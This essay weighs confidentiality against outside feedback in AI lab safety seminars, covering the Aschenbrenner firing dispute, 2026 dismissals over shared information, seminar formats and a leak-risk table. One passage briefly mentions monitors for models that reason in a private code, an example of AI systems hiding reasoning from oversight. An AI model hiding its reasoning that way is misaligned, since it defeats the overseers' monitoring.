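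### The document that Aschenbrenner shared

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that he was one of two researchers dismissed over alleged leaks.

Aschenbrenner gave his side on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered this harmless because the company had already announced a four-year plan for Superalignment.

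He also said that sharing safety ideas with outsiders for feedback was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". He said the more important reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to board members criticising OpenAI's security. He had received a formal warning over the memo, and he said OpenAI told him it was why he was being fired and not just warned again.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Her statement doesn't settle whether the line about 2027 was a secret. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* repeats his account, and OpenAI didn't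 respond to Transformer's request for comment.

The dispute matters for seminars because outside feedback is one of the main benefits of inviting guests to work-in-progress meetings. If Aschenbrenner is right about the old norm, staff could lose their jobs for something their colleagues did all the time. If OpenAI is right, an experienced researcher checked a document carefully and still missed confidential material. Either way, a cautious colleague would probably stop showing unfinished work to outsiders.

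In a similar case in 2026, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside group that tests AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*. The News International's *OpenAI takes action against three researchers over sensitive information* (2026) describes all three as researchers and quotes OpenAI as saying they had violated its policies. The three are presumably Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who complained in an open letter that OpenAI's rules were unclear. These reports describe the enforcement of existing policies. It is unknown whether any of the three companies introduced a new rule about internal meetings in 2026.

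### How a team can still meet

A team can open its seminar to almost anyone by discussing only published papers. This works well for teaching newcomers, but the most useful comment on a paper is often "we tried that and it didn't work". That comment reveals an internal result and could save a competitor three months of work, so members would have to keep it for colleagues with the right clearance.

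A team can run an open series for published work and a restricted one for internal results. In the restricted series, people can offer real criticism of an unfinished project, provided that everyone there has access to the project. But somebody has to keep the attendee list up to date, and even a session's title may reveal a project's existence to people who aren't invited. A restricted series is also little help to a new employee still waiting for clearance.

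Outside speakers can present their own work without hearing anything internal, but the audience's questions can still give something away. If five people ask whether a monitoring method works on models that reason in a private code, the speaker may guess that the company has built such a model. A sensible precaution is to ask only general questions while the guest is there and continue the discussion after they leave, although the speaker then can't help with the problem the team cares about most.

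If a session isn't recorded, there is no recording to steal, and people may be more willing to suggest ideas they aren't sure of. However, attendees can still repeat what they heard, and colleagues who were absent lose the chance to spot mistakes.

These accounts describe restricted sessions only in MIRI's rooms and at its retreats. It is unknown whether the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind use any of these arrangements.

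### Leaks and missed mistakes

A rough calculation can compare the risk of a leak with the benefit of more critics, assuming that everyone acts independently. If each person in Amodei's company of 1,000 has only a 0.3 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leaker is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Suppose also that each person who sees an experiment has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw in it.

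| People who know | Chance that someone spots the flaw | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 6% |
| 120 | Almost 100% | 30% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

On these invented figures, going from 5 people to 20 more than doubles the chance of catching the mistake and adds less than five percentage points to the risk of a leak. Going from 20 to 120 raises the risk of a leak much more than the chance of catching the mistake. The figures therefore support keeping some results within a team, but give little reason to hide them from most of its members. The tradeoff changes if a leak would be catastrophic, or if the one person who would recognise the flaw works in a different compartment.

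Amodei noted that some secrets amount to a one-line equation while others are more complicated. A listener could remember the equation after a seminar, but would struggle to reproduce a complicated training process from an hour of slides.

Presenters can often get useful criticism without revealing confidential details. For example, a colleague can ask whether the test examples also appeared in the training data without knowing what makes the training efficient. But a colleague judging whether a monitor will work on a new model may need to know how the company trained that model, which may be what the company wants to keep secret.
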